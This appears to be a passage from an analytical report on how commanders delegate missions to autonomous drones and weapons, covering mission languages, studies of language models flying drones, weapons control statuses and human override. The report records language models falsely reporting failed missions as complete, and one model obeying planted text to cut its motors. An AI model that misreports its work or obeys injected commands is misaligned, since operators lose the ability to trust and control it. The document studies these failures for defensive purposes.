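| A prohibition | Don't cross the river | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
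| A stipulation | Be over the quarry by noon | Include this, or report that it can't |
| A policy | An early warning is worth several false alarms | Choose whatever scores best under the policy |

If the vehicles use the farm track, software given only a plan still fulfills it by circling over the quarry, but software given the goal would have to look for another way to provide the warning or report that it has none.

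Playbook, the system Miller helped to build, is named after the books of set moves that American football teams rehearse. In an early prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, or suppression of enemy air defences. For airfield denial, the software's task model already includes the mission's usual phases (flying in, attacking and flying out) and the option of suppressing air defences first. The operator must still supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous.

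After that, the operator can have an automated planner finish the plan, or go down a level and specify more. For the flight in, for instance, the operator can choose between flying in formation and dispersing, and restrict the altitude. The planner fills in whatever the operator leaves open and reports when it can't find a workable plan, perhaps because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a complete plan for several aircraft. During the flight, a separate component makes small adjustments in response to events.

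A play specifies part of the method as well as the aim. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of football's "Hail Mary", in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in countless different patterns, but if the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, it isn't a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. A "watch road" play would likewise let the software choose altitudes and turning points, but the commander could count on it to watch a road. Fixing part of the method makes the machine easier to predict, but it also rules out good ideas that don't fit the play.

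In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman use this approach to revise the idea of a level of automation, which Parasuraman had earlier helped divide into four functions. They treat a level as a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks. An operator can therefore give the software wide freedom over the flight to the target and almost none over the attack, and can change either setting during planning.

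In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook on a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or both. In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

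In the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces worked better with four robots but not with eight, possibly because choosing how to delegate takes effort. This weakens the case for having one operator direct dozens of drones through a flexible interface, though the result comes from a game with simple rules and from software more than twenty years old.

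Plays and plans also work badly when the commander can't foresee the situation. For those cases Miller proposes policies, which state how much the commander values different outcomes. One prototype used policies to allocate scarce radio bandwidth. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 if the information is from a particular satellite and for a reconnaissance task on behalf of a particular division. The software checks the rules, normally from the most specific to the least, and applies the first one that matches.

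Each superior can also have a policy and decide how it combines with those below. Suppose a junior commander rates a request at 0.9. The next commander up rates it at 0.5 and overrides subordinates, so the rating becomes 0.5. The commander above that rates it at 0.7 and averages the two, so the final rating is 0.6. This method carries priorities down a hierarchy, and it comes closer to intent than a play does because it still gives guidance when the plan has failed. But someone has to choose the numbers. If the policy for the road mission rewards each kilometre of road that the aircraft inspects, the software will keep patrolling the road and may neglect the quarry.

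Miller described both prototypes as proofs of concept, and neither supported all five kinds of delegation. Miller also conceded that a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

### Formal mission languages

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020) describes a stricter approach from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Its Autonomous Vehicle Command Language expresses a mission as a set of goals and fixes in advance what the vehicle does after each one. In the paper's sample mission, an undersea vehicle first searches area A. If the search succeeds, the vehicle takes environmental samples there. If the search fails, the vehicle moves on to search area B. It then goes to a rendezvous in area C, whether or not it found anything in B, and finally to the recovery point. If sampling fails, it goes straight to the recovery point.

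In a later example, drones help a ship's crew rescue a sailor who has fallen overboard. Each goal has a third possible outcome, called a violation, for when a mission constraint fails. A drone flies to the sailor's expected position. If it finds the sailor, it starts tracking. If it finds nobody, it begins a wider search. If it would break a constraint, it goes to a step that diagnoses the problem. The road mission might look like this in the same form.

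| Goal | After success | After failure | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly to the quarry | Goal 2 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Watch for armoured vehicles | Vehicle found: goal 3 | Six o'clock and no vehicle: goal 4 | Wind pushes the aircraft towards the river: goal 4 |
| 3. Report the vehicle | Village acknowledges: goal 2 | No acknowledgement: goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Return to the village | Mission complete | Mission abort | Mission abort |

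Writing the table exposes questions that the spoken order left open. A watch that ends with no vehicle counts here as a failure, even though everyone hopes for that result. The aircraft goes home if nobody acknowledges its report, which makes sense because it flies twice as fast as the vehicles drive and would reach the village first.

To check such missions, Brutzman and Blais first use standard software for structured documents to confirm that the order follows the grammar of the language and that its numbers are valid. A program then uses an ontology, a formal dictionary of concepts and the relations between them, to search the mission for missing steps and contradictions. A report with the same title for the arms maker Raytheon, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, adds simulation before anyone loads the orders into a vehicle, and applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing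 difficulty.

They also propose that an officer should be able to read the mission and say either that they understand and approve it or that their own team could carry it out. If the officer can't, the mission probably needs clearer wording. This check is a demanding form of read-back because the officer approves the same document the machine will execute, so no later translation can change its meaning.

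A contradiction checker can prove that every goal leads to a defined next step or end, but it can't detect that the orders send an aircraft to watch the wrong end of the road. Each branch also depends on a test such as "vehicle found", and the recognition software used for that test can be wrong. Brutzman and Blais accept machine learning for identifying objects but not for following rules of engagement, so their well-defined orders still depend on some statistical guesses.

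One of their scenarios shows the harm a missing step can cause. Drones protecting a hospital ship pick up electronic signals that resemble an attack. In one version, they respond without further checks and hit a friendly vessel. In the better version, they must first identify the source and compare it with other information, and they need a human commander's authority to use lethal force. Without that authority, they raise the alarm and search for the sender. The language makes the extra step easy to write and easy for an officer to see, but someone still has to think to include it.

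### Plain speech and the Orchestrator challenge

Most commanders have no time to write structured documents. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by many vehicles of different types. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), users should be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without menus or programming. The unit ran the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for fielding drones in large numbers.

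Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains the demand for swarms. The group's predecessor, Replicator, aimed to buy thousands of drones quickly and missed its August 2025 goal. Staffing the drones was a bigger problem than buying them, because commanders can't spare a soldier to fly each one. Earlier American trials with groups of machines had used simple or choreographed manoeuvres.

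Companies had until 25 January to apply, and the winners had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection. The contest ran in stages of increasing difficulty, planned to take about six months in total, and a company that failed a stage dropped out. The Defense Innovation Unit appears to have published no results by early December 2026, so the contest shows what the Pentagon wants but not yet whether the software can do it.

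Some of the sample commands in the guidance, which Breaking Defense reported, are much harder for software to carry out than others. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names the vehicles and a standard formation, so the software needs little beyond a geometry routine. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait, unless a threat crosses a certain line. A hovering drone uses its battery to hold position, so the software has to decide whether the drone may land. It also has to decide what counts as a threat, and the command doesn't cover what to do when one crosses the line. The guidance also calls for the software to replan when it can't reach a human.

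### A thousand flights with language models in command

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, measured how well large language models fly drones from orders in plain English. They built a server that limits the model to 98 commands and queries, such as taking off or flying to a point. The model reads the order, requests a command, sees the result and chooses the next one. The server also checks every request against limits on altitude, speed and position before anything reaches the autopilot, because Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an untrustworthy commander.

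The study included 1,037 scored trials of 22 models; 21 flew simulated aircraft and six flew real ones. Whether a trial passed depended on flight records, not on what the model reported. In the main part of the study, eleven models flew eight missions five times each on two simulated autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Six missions were routine: taking off, holding and landing; flying 60 metres north; flying a square; loading and flying a mission plan; flying out and back; and changing an autopilot setting.

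| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six routine missions on ArduPilot | Models passed between 75.9% and 100% of trials, and eight of eleven passed at least 90% |
| The same missions on PX4 | Between 60% and 100%, and seven of eleven passed at least 90% |
| Hold for about ten seconds | 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds |
| Order to fly 50 km away, outside the permitted zone | No aircraft left in 110 trials: models declined in 48, the server refused in 62 |
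| Find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return | 37 of 51 passed |
| Start and supervise a long survey | 3 of 9 passed |
| Real quadcopters in netted cages | 25 of 27 passed |

The high pass rates for routine missions exclude the ten-second hold. When Ramos Silva and Burke required it, only one model reached 90% on ArduPilot and three on PX4. Models struggled because a language model has no clock. In this system, it could let time pass only by making another request, so the length of a hold depended on how many times it requested the aircraft's status and how slowly it replied. A more capable model would have the same problem. The solution is a timed wait command on the server, and the same applies to any task in an order that has a deadline.

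More worryingly, models reported success in 62 of the 124 trials that failed. In five of these, the server had sent a false message that the mission was complete. In 23, it had sent a true message that was easy to misread, most often "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the aircraft hadn't yet moved. The other 34 false reports came from the models alone. One model reported its mission complete while also giving the aircraft's position, which was 1,209 metres from the launch point. A commander should therefore confirm completion with the part of the system that tracks the aircraft, and use the model's summary only for convenience.

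The pass rates are hard to apply to military use for several reasons. Ramos Silva and Burke reran some failed trials after fixing defects in their server but almost never repeated successful ones, so some rates are upper estimates. When they did repeat 17 successful trials, three failed. On the other hand, a server fault caused 13 failures on PX4, and the model's plan was correct in 11 of them. Small models running on a laptop did badly. Two of them passed two of eight missions each, and another passed one, which matters to any force that expects to operate without a link to a data centre.

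A script with no language model passed every mission it flew on ArduPilot and, once the server worked, all 40 runs on PX4. It was also faster and kept exact time, so a script or a play is the better choice for the road mission as planned. The language model is useful when the order leaves something to find out, such as the location of the nearest hospital, or when an operator has to give an unusual order quickly.

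### Checking against the order during the mission

Many systems translate an order once and then run the resulting plan until it succeeds or fails. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is fragile when targets move, and proposes a language model that keeps checking whether the drones are following the operator's intent. When an operator gives an order, the model sorts it into one of three types: hold a stationary formation, track a target, or search for one. It also stores a summary of the intent. At regular intervals it compares the drones' positions with the summary and, if they don't match, gives the drones new reference positions.

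Between checks, an ordinary controller keeps each drone in place relative to its neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the formation can drift. If the error is *e* just after a check, then *t* seconds later it is at most *e* × exp(−*λt*) + (*w*/*λ*) × (1 − exp(−*λt*)), where *w* is the largest disturbance, such as wind, and *λ* measures how strongly the network of neighbours pulls the drones back into place. With *λ* at 0.5 per second and *w* at 1 metre per second, the limit for an initial error of 10 metres falls to about 3 metres in four seconds and eventually approaches 2 metres. The proof assumes that the drones keep the same neighbours between checks.

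This flight guarantee covers only the distance between the drones and the formation the language model chose. To extend it to the formation the order called for, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the model's error in interpreting the order stays below some limit. They don't prove this, though it is what a commander would most want proved.

The three types of order also cause trouble because none of them means "keep watching after you find one". In the search type, the search ends when one drone finds the target, and all the drones then gather around it. If both aircraft were flying over the road when the first armoured vehicle appeared, they would leave their positions to form up around it, and a second vehicle could pass the quarry unseen. Regular checks wouldn't catch this, because the drones' behaviour would match the stored summary.

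Other researchers are removing the list of commands. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that turn camera images and an instruction such as "fly to the red building" directly into flight commands. Sa and colleagues define success as a final scene that satisfies the instruction. In practice, a human judge, another model or a set of fixed tests decides whether it does. A purely direct system makes no explicit plan for the whole flight, so a commander has no plan to check before take-off. Sa and colleagues favour designs that combine a slower reasoning module with a faster one for movement, which could again give someone a chance to check the plan.

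### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

The commander's order can go wrong even when the software works correctly. Suppose an aircraft patrols evenly back and forth between the quarry and the bridge. It covers the whole road and reports every armoured vehicle it sees, as the order requires. A vehicle passes the quarry just after the aircraft has turned towards the bridge. The aircraft reaches the bridge ten minutes later, turns back, and meets the vehicle after another 3 minutes and 20 seconds. By then the vehicle is about 8.3 kilometres from the village, so the villagers get 16 minutes and 40 seconds of warning when they needed 20 minutes. Circling over the quarry would have given them 30 minutes, but the aircraft would have neglected most of the road it was supposed to watch.

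Miller explains in *Trust and Delegation* why human subordinates make fewer mistakes of this kind. A football captain doesn't have to forbid players to shoot their opponents, because everyone on the field knows the same rules of the game and of the society around it. Miller calls this shared background a "backplane", against which people judge any instruction. It keeps orders short and lets a quarterback who can't make the planned pass run with the ball, because the play was meant to gain ground. Machines have only fragments of such a background, such as a rule to return to a set point when the radio link fails or an alert when fuel runs low.

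The easiest remedy is to state the purpose in the order as a condition the software can test. "Report vehicles at least 20 minutes before they could reach the village" rules out the even patrol, the bad handover and the move to the bridge in fog. Such a condition can't cover everything, and a commander who tried to list every assumption would have to write an order as detailed as a computer program.

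Read-back can catch some of the rest if it describes consequences. A commander would quickly approve "Patrolling the road between the bridge and the quarry until six." "The shortest warning under this plan is 16 minutes, because the quarry is out of sight for part of each patrol" gives the commander a reason to object, even if nobody told the software that the villagers needed 20 minutes. The best read-backs are probably short and focus on the part of the plan where a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

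Questions serve a similar purpose when an order has two plausible readings. In Miller's example, a subordinate answers a dangerous order with "I can do that but I may not come back" and asks whether the superior is sure. Miller would have software do the same when a play would use up an aircraft's fuel reserve. A question is worth asking when the two readings lead to different actions and the wrong one could do serious harm. Taking two minutes of the commander's time matters little before take-off, but once a vehicle has passed the quarry, it uses up two of the villagers' 20 minutes. Miller's argument for such questions is conceptual, and no experiment shows how many misunderstandings they catch.

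A person also has to confirm dangerous commands. Before carrying one out, Ramos Silva and Burke's server asked the language model to confirm it by returning a one-time code. To test this, they planted text in the model's input telling it to cut the motors. With its reasoning mode off, one model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, although the aircraft was on the ground each time. With reasoning on, the same model refused every time. The code stopped forged and accidental commands, but it couldn't stop a model that had accepted the planted instruction. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor send, such as a button for the operator, but they haven't built one.

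### Whether machines understand intent

People who build these systems often describe them as understanding what a commander wants. The Orchestrator announcement asks for a capability for "understanding, tasking and coordinating" vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues write that their supervisor always keeps the drones' commands aligned with the user's intention. On a sceptical view, the software follows a model of the order, made of task types, branches or learned associations between words and commands, and the commander's purpose influences it only as far as the model captures that purpose.

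The sceptics are clearly right about playbooks and formal mission languages, and the designers would probably agree. Playbook includes flying in as part of airfield denial because someone put that into its task model, and the mission language works because it leaves little to interpretation.

Language models make the question harder. Ramos Silva and Burke saw behaviour that resembled early disciplined initiative. On a real quadcopter, one model found that the aircraft was already armed but its takeoff request had been refused, so it checked the flight mode and took off using a different command. In most of the routine missions where the server refused a command, the model found another way and still passed. These models have much of the everyday knowledge that Miller found missing from machines in 2014. But models in Ramos Silva and Burke's study also took "success" to mean that an aircraft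 had arrived when it had only accepted an order, a mistake that a new pilot would soon learn to avoid.

It would be enough for a commander to know whether the software changes its plan when the purpose changes but the task stays the same, without settling what understanding is. For example, a commander could order the software to watch the road and report armoured vehicles, once so that villagers can escape and once so that headquarters can count a column before deciding what to do. To warn the villagers, an aircraft should stay near the quarry and report the first vehicle at once. To count the column, it should follow until it has seen the last vehicle, and reporting twenty minutes later might do no harm. If the software produces the same plan both times, the purpose had no effect on the plan, even if the software can paraphrase the commander's intent well. Ramos Silva and Burke's missions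 can't show whether a change of purpose changes the plan, because they tested neither ambiguous orders nor changes of plan in flight.

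## Limits set in advance: area, time, targets and risk

A commander who can't be sure that software has interpreted the purpose of an order correctly can still restrict what it may do. The unarmed aircraft over the road already has two such limits: it may not cross the river, and its watch ends at six. Limits matter much more once a machine may use force, because a commander can't undo a missile strike on the wrong vehicle the way they can correct a bad report.

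### Six kinds of limit

Suppose the commander sends an armed aircraft to the road and lets it attack armoured vehicles without further approval. The commander could limit that permission in six ways.

| Limit | Order | What the aircraft must sense | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Attack only within 200 metres of the road | Its own position and the target's | A wrong position fix moves the whole zone |
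| Duration | Attack only until six | The time | Friendly troops reach the road at five |
| Type of target | Attack only armoured vehicles heading for the village | Shape and direction of travel | The software takes a tractor for an armoured car |
| Number of actions | Fire no more than two missiles | Its own launches | It spends the second on a wreck |
| Permitted effects | Don't fire within 300 metres of an occupied building | Buildings, and whether anyone is inside | A family shelters in a barn that looks empty |
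| Acceptable risk | Fire only if the chance of a wrong identification is below 1% | Its own uncertainty | The software is confident and wrong |

Software enforces a limit on area by checking an aircraft's position against a boundary on a map, called a geofence. If satellite navigation places the aircraft 400 metres east of its true position, the area where it can actually fly shifts 400 metres west, and the software still registers full compliance. The geofence must also apply to the target, since a missile can leave the zone while the aircraft stays inside. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses geofences as part of "active shields", a 1980s idea for weapons with built-in constraints against offensive use. The owner of such a weapon could remove the constraint or build other weapons without it, so a geofence is dependable only if there is dependable control over who can edit it.

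An area limit works better when innocent people know about it, but the drivers on the village road have not been told. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes base defence zones, which extend no further than the reach of a base's short-range weapons and have set procedures for entry, exit and identification. Prohibited airspace at two US submarine bases similarly keeps low-flying traffic away, so an intruder stands out. An intrusion alerts the guards, who then decide how to respond.

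Time limits are the easiest to enforce because clocks are reliable. Choosing the limit is harder, because it requires guessing how long the commander's understanding of the situation will remain accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes airspace orders that apply for defined periods and that planners often revise when operations are busy. An aircraft that takes off under a two o'clock order will keep following it after a three o'clock revision unless someone can send it the revision.

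Limits on targets depend on what the weapon can recognize. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a fire-and-forget missile that homes in on radars. If a second radar is transmitting nearby, the missile can't determine from the instruction "attack radars" which one the pilot meant. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), some long-range anti-ship missiles can already pick out particular ships in a group, within parameters that designers or operators set beforehand.

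Limits on risk need reliable probabilities, which recognition software may not provide. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) imagines a ground vehicle whose sensor reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence. The software may be labelling every vehicle a truck because of fog, or the enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool it. The 95% measures how well the image fits what the software learned, not the probability that a truck is there.

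A limit on the risk of each attack does not limit the total risk, even if the estimated probability is accurate. If each attack has a 1% chance of a wrong identification, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2% over two independent attacks and about 40% over fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A limit on risk therefore also requires a limit on the number of attacks. An aircraft can easily count its own launches, but two aircraft out of contact with each other may each launch the full number allowed.

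Limits on effects are hard for software to obey because no sensor measures harm before it happens. Devitt suggests that a commander might one day give software the constraint "0% harms to civilians". Designers would have to substitute something measurable, such as distance from buildings, which fails as a safeguard when people are away from the mapped buildings.

Engineers can generally enforce limits on the machine's own state (its position, clock and remaining missiles) more reliably than limits that depend on the outside world. A commander who doubts the recognition software can partly compensate by setting a smaller area, a shorter period and fewer missiles. These limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake, though they don't make a mistake less likely in any one attack.

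### Weapons control status

Air defence units have worked with preset limits for decades, because attacking aircraft and missiles leave little time for discussion. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces American automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack (CNAS, 2021). From the late 1950s, the SAGE system combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one. The operators then ordered the interception.

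A commander today can set limits for many units with a single phrase, the weapons control status. The U.S. Army (2020) lists three such statuses in its field manual on air and missile defence.

| Status | What units may fire at | An aircraft that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a superior's order | Not a target unless it attacks or a superior orders it |
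| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile | Not a target unless it attacks |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | A permitted target |

The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that crews may fire on an aircraft they can't identify only under weapons free. The senior air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a status for a particular area and time. The status can also apply to one kind of weapon or one type of aircraft, so a commander could put a battery on weapons tight against helicopters and weapons free against drones.

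A weapons tight order works only if "hostile" has been defined. Both sides may fly the same type of aircraft, so the U.S. Army also uses behaviour to identify hostile ones. Units may treat an aircraft as hostile if it begins an attack, seems to be in position for one, or doesn't transmit a friendly identification code. A drone may count as hostile because it is watching friendly troops, and a ballistic missile because of its trajectory. These criteria are clear enough for software to apply, but a friendly pilot flying straight home with a broken transponder could meet two of them, because the aircraft would send no code and might seem to be in position to attack.

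### Preset rules in Aegis and Patriot

Some air defence systems can apply such rules and fire without a further human decision. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three American systems that can do so under defined conditions: the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missile system, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. On Aegis ships, the rules are called doctrine statements. Each one specifies an automatic response to radar tracks that meet set conditions, such as speed, height and direction. The actual values for these conditions are secret. The crew choose which statements to activate.

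Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The psychologist John Hawley, who began working with the system in the late 1970s, describes them in an account published by CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, operators still made the decisions, with slightly more computer support than they had with Patriot's predecessor, Hawk. Automatic mode was a much larger change from Hawk.

In automatic mode, people make their main decisions before the target appears, when they choose the rules and switch the mode on. They can still make exceptions with an "engage hold" order, which stops Patriot from automatically attacking a particular target, though missiles already in flight continue. The U.S. Army uses the order mainly to prevent a second attack on a target while the first is under way, so it serves to limit the number of actions.

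Rules that match incoming missiles can also match other objects, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. Services also differ in how much their crews rely on the rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. Two services can therefore give similar automation different amounts of freedom through training and procedure alone.

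### Applying the statuses to other autonomous weapons

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, proposes that commanders set a weapons control status for every autonomous weapon. US policy already requires such weapons to complete each engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and the statuses would add a vocabulary that officers know. The status might be free or tight in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, with little civilian traffic, but it would be hold in the middle of Tehran. The essay's best argument is that a status makes accountability clearer, because it "is a decision with a name and an owner", whereas responsibility for an algorithm's settings can be hard to trace.

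The vocabulary of weapons control statuses would help, but the statuses offer less protection than the essay assumes. Air defenders can use identification codes, published air routes and radar tracks to identify aircraft. They have no equivalent for a lorry, so "positively identified as hostile" is much harder to establish on a road. Weapons free offers even less protection, since a lone merchant ship in the strait would be a permitted target unless somebody had identified it as friendly.

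A status also works differently for a machine than for people. A missile crew on weapons free can still hold fire when they recognise an airliner, because the status permits them to shoot without requiring it, whereas software attacks whatever its rules allow. Even weapons hold permits self-defence, so somebody would have to define in advance what a machine may treat as an attack on itself, and in central Tehran that definition would matter more than the status.

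### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a much more detailed document. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. People can't follow every decision when a system acts very fast, when hundreds of machines act at once, or when an undersea vehicle does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt asks whether a commander could make those decisions beforehand and still be responsible for them.

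To write an advance *control* directive, a commander, lawyers, engineers and other specialists would first simulate the operation, slowing down a fast one or speeding up a slow one until they could follow and question each choice. The commander would then sign a directive that describes the machine and the conditions it can handle, the missions and parameters it may accept, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for which behaviour. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, and the records to keep for later review. Superiors would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

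A directive should also cover inaction. In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed vessel comes across a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. Helping would reveal the vessel's position, and without instructions it would probably sail past. A planning team with a week to think may be more likely to foresee such a case than an officer giving a quick order.

Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't foresee the choices that will arise. War is at least as unpredictable, but Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to certain functions, and planners may be able to foresee enough about those. This is plausible for a robot searching a collapsed mine, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but much less so for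 an armed aircraft over a road that civilians use.

The analogy has two further weaknesses. When a care directive doesn't cover a case, a doctor or relative can consider what the patient would have wanted. Under Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, and nobody is there to interpret the document when none of them fits. Doctors also respect a care directive because patients have a right to decide about their own bodies, and a commander has no comparable right over the people on the road. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders take no physical risk when they sign, and answers that they risk blame and moral injury. That gives commanders a reason to take care, but the people on the road still haven't consented.

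The medical comparison is more useful as a standard for preparation. Courts give more weight to a care directive when the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts. By the same reasoning, a commander who signed after seeing only favourable test results has not given proper authorisation. Devitt offers a method and leaves the specific legal and operational limits to each state. The first directive for any system would take a lot of work, but later ones could reuse most of it.

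### Synthesized command and control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's authority into the software by translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape each automated decision throughout the mission. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they argue that approving the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked the targets, and that approving every earlier step would be too slow.

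They describe a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, like the bass and treble in music. The low frequencies are things that rarely change, such as intent and policy, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. Commanders give each frequency *f* a weight W(*f*), which is applied to the machine's activity A(*f*) to produce the governed behaviour S(*f*). In the simplest reading, S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). With a weight of 1 on slow components and 0.2 on fast ones, the aircraft would keep watching the quarry and largely ignore a car that turned off the road.

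This makes some sense for movement, which software can damp by degrees, but less for firing, because an aircraft either launches a missile or doesn't. Some threshold has to turn the weighted result into a decision to fire or not, and that threshold is the commander's real limit. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to set it. They also define S(*f*) in one place as the machine's behaviour and in another as the supervisor's constraints.

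The article's mixture of constraints and weights also blurs Miller's distinction between prohibitions and policies. Suppose the aircraft loses 5 points for crossing the river and gains 8 for destroying an armoured vehicle. It will cross to destroy the vehicle, whereas a constraint against crossing would keep it on its side whatever the reward. The article doesn't say which parts of a commander's authority should be constraints and which should be weights, and it reports no test of the model.

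Annett and Giordano had been more cautious eight months earlier. In their September 2025 essay for INSS, the same model required immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets, and they defended the resulting delay as worthwhile. In 2026 they call the rule that a human must approve lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". Their point about late approval is a good reason to add human guidance earlier, but it doesn't justify removing the final approval, and a force with enough time could have both.

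### Tight limits and loose ones

A limit that makes a machine more predictable also removes some of the initiative that a commander's intent is supposed to allow. For example, if an aircraft may search only a road, the commander knows where it will be, but it won't find a vehicle on a nearby farm track. If it may search anywhere within five kilometres, it could find the vehicle, or it could spend an hour following a tractor instead.

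Hepworth and colleagues worry more about tight limits. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages people to micromanage them, which wastes the abilities of more capable machines. Human armies have had the same problem. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. The soldiers could abandon the plan when it stopped working because they understood its purpose. Software given the same freedom without that understanding might not do any better.

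There is also a moral case for tight limits. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that even weapons that learn, and are therefore hard to predict, may sometimes be acceptable under restricted conditions. A commander who can't predict which vehicle an aircraft will attack may still know that it can attack only on an empty stretch of road, and only for ten minutes.

The trade-off is less severe if the commander sets separate limits for each step of the execution chain, wide for searching and narrow for firing. The system then warns of the vehicle on the farm track, which serves the purpose of the order, and a person decides what to do next. This slows attacks somewhat but keeps nearly all of the initiative that matters on this mission.

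The U.S. Army lets subordinate commanders raise the air raid warning level for their area but not lower it below the one their superior has set. Software could likewise be allowed to tighten its own limits during a mission, for example by refusing to fire in fog, while only a person could loosen them.

### Whether an earlier decision still counts as judgement

If a commander sets the limits at noon and an aircraft fires at four, it isn't clear that anyone has judged that particular attack. US policy requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that the policy doesn't require a human in the loop.

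Several writers think human judgement exercised before a weapon is activated can be enough. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds that people can build in control much earlier in a weapon's life, and that the law of armed conflict doesn't explicitly require human control. Devitt argues that careful reasoning can't be rushed, so a calm decision beforehand may be better than a hurried one at the time. People also feel responsible for delayed results, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting.

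The other side replies that a commander who approves attacks on armoured vehicles in general hasn't decided to attack a particular one, which may have refugees riding on it or a crew trying to surrender. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross insists on effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* would prohibit weapons with no human on the loop but accept some supervised ones. The law also requires commanders to judge for themselves whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which depends on who is nearby when the missile lands.

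Both sides have a point, but what has changed between the decision and the attack matters more than how many hours have passed. A ship's captain who activates a rule against very fast, low-flying missiles relies on no airliner flying like that, which will still be true at four o'clock. The commander of the armed aircraft relies on the villagers staying off the road, which could stop being true in five minutes, and the aircraft may be unable to tell. The commander has therefore made a prediction about the later attack, rather than a judgement that covers it, as the captain has. A commander should base a time limit on how quickly the most important facts could change, even if the aircraft has enough battery to stay until six.

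## How people intervene: approval, veto, override and recall

A commander who sets an armed aircraft's limits at noon cannot know that villagers will be walking along the road at 3:50 p.m. Someone watching the video at that time would see them and could keep the aircraft from firing, but only with a control that has the right effect and works in the time left.

### Seven ways to intervene

A person can change what a delegated system is doing in at least seven ways. The table applies them to the armed aircraft over the road.

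| Intervention | What the person must know | Signal that must arrive | What the aircraft does next | If the signal never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | What the aircraft proposes to attack, and who is nearby | "Yes" to that attack | Attacks | Doesn't attack |
| Veto | The same, before time runs out | "No" to that attack | Drops the attack and keeps searching | Attacks |
| Pause | That something may be wrong | "Hold" | Circles without firing until someone releases it | Carries on |
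| Redirect | A better place to search, or a better task | A new area, route or task | Makes a new plan | Keeps to the old plan |
| Take manual control | Its position, speed and current mode, and how to fly it | A steady stream of steering commands | Follows them | Flies itself |
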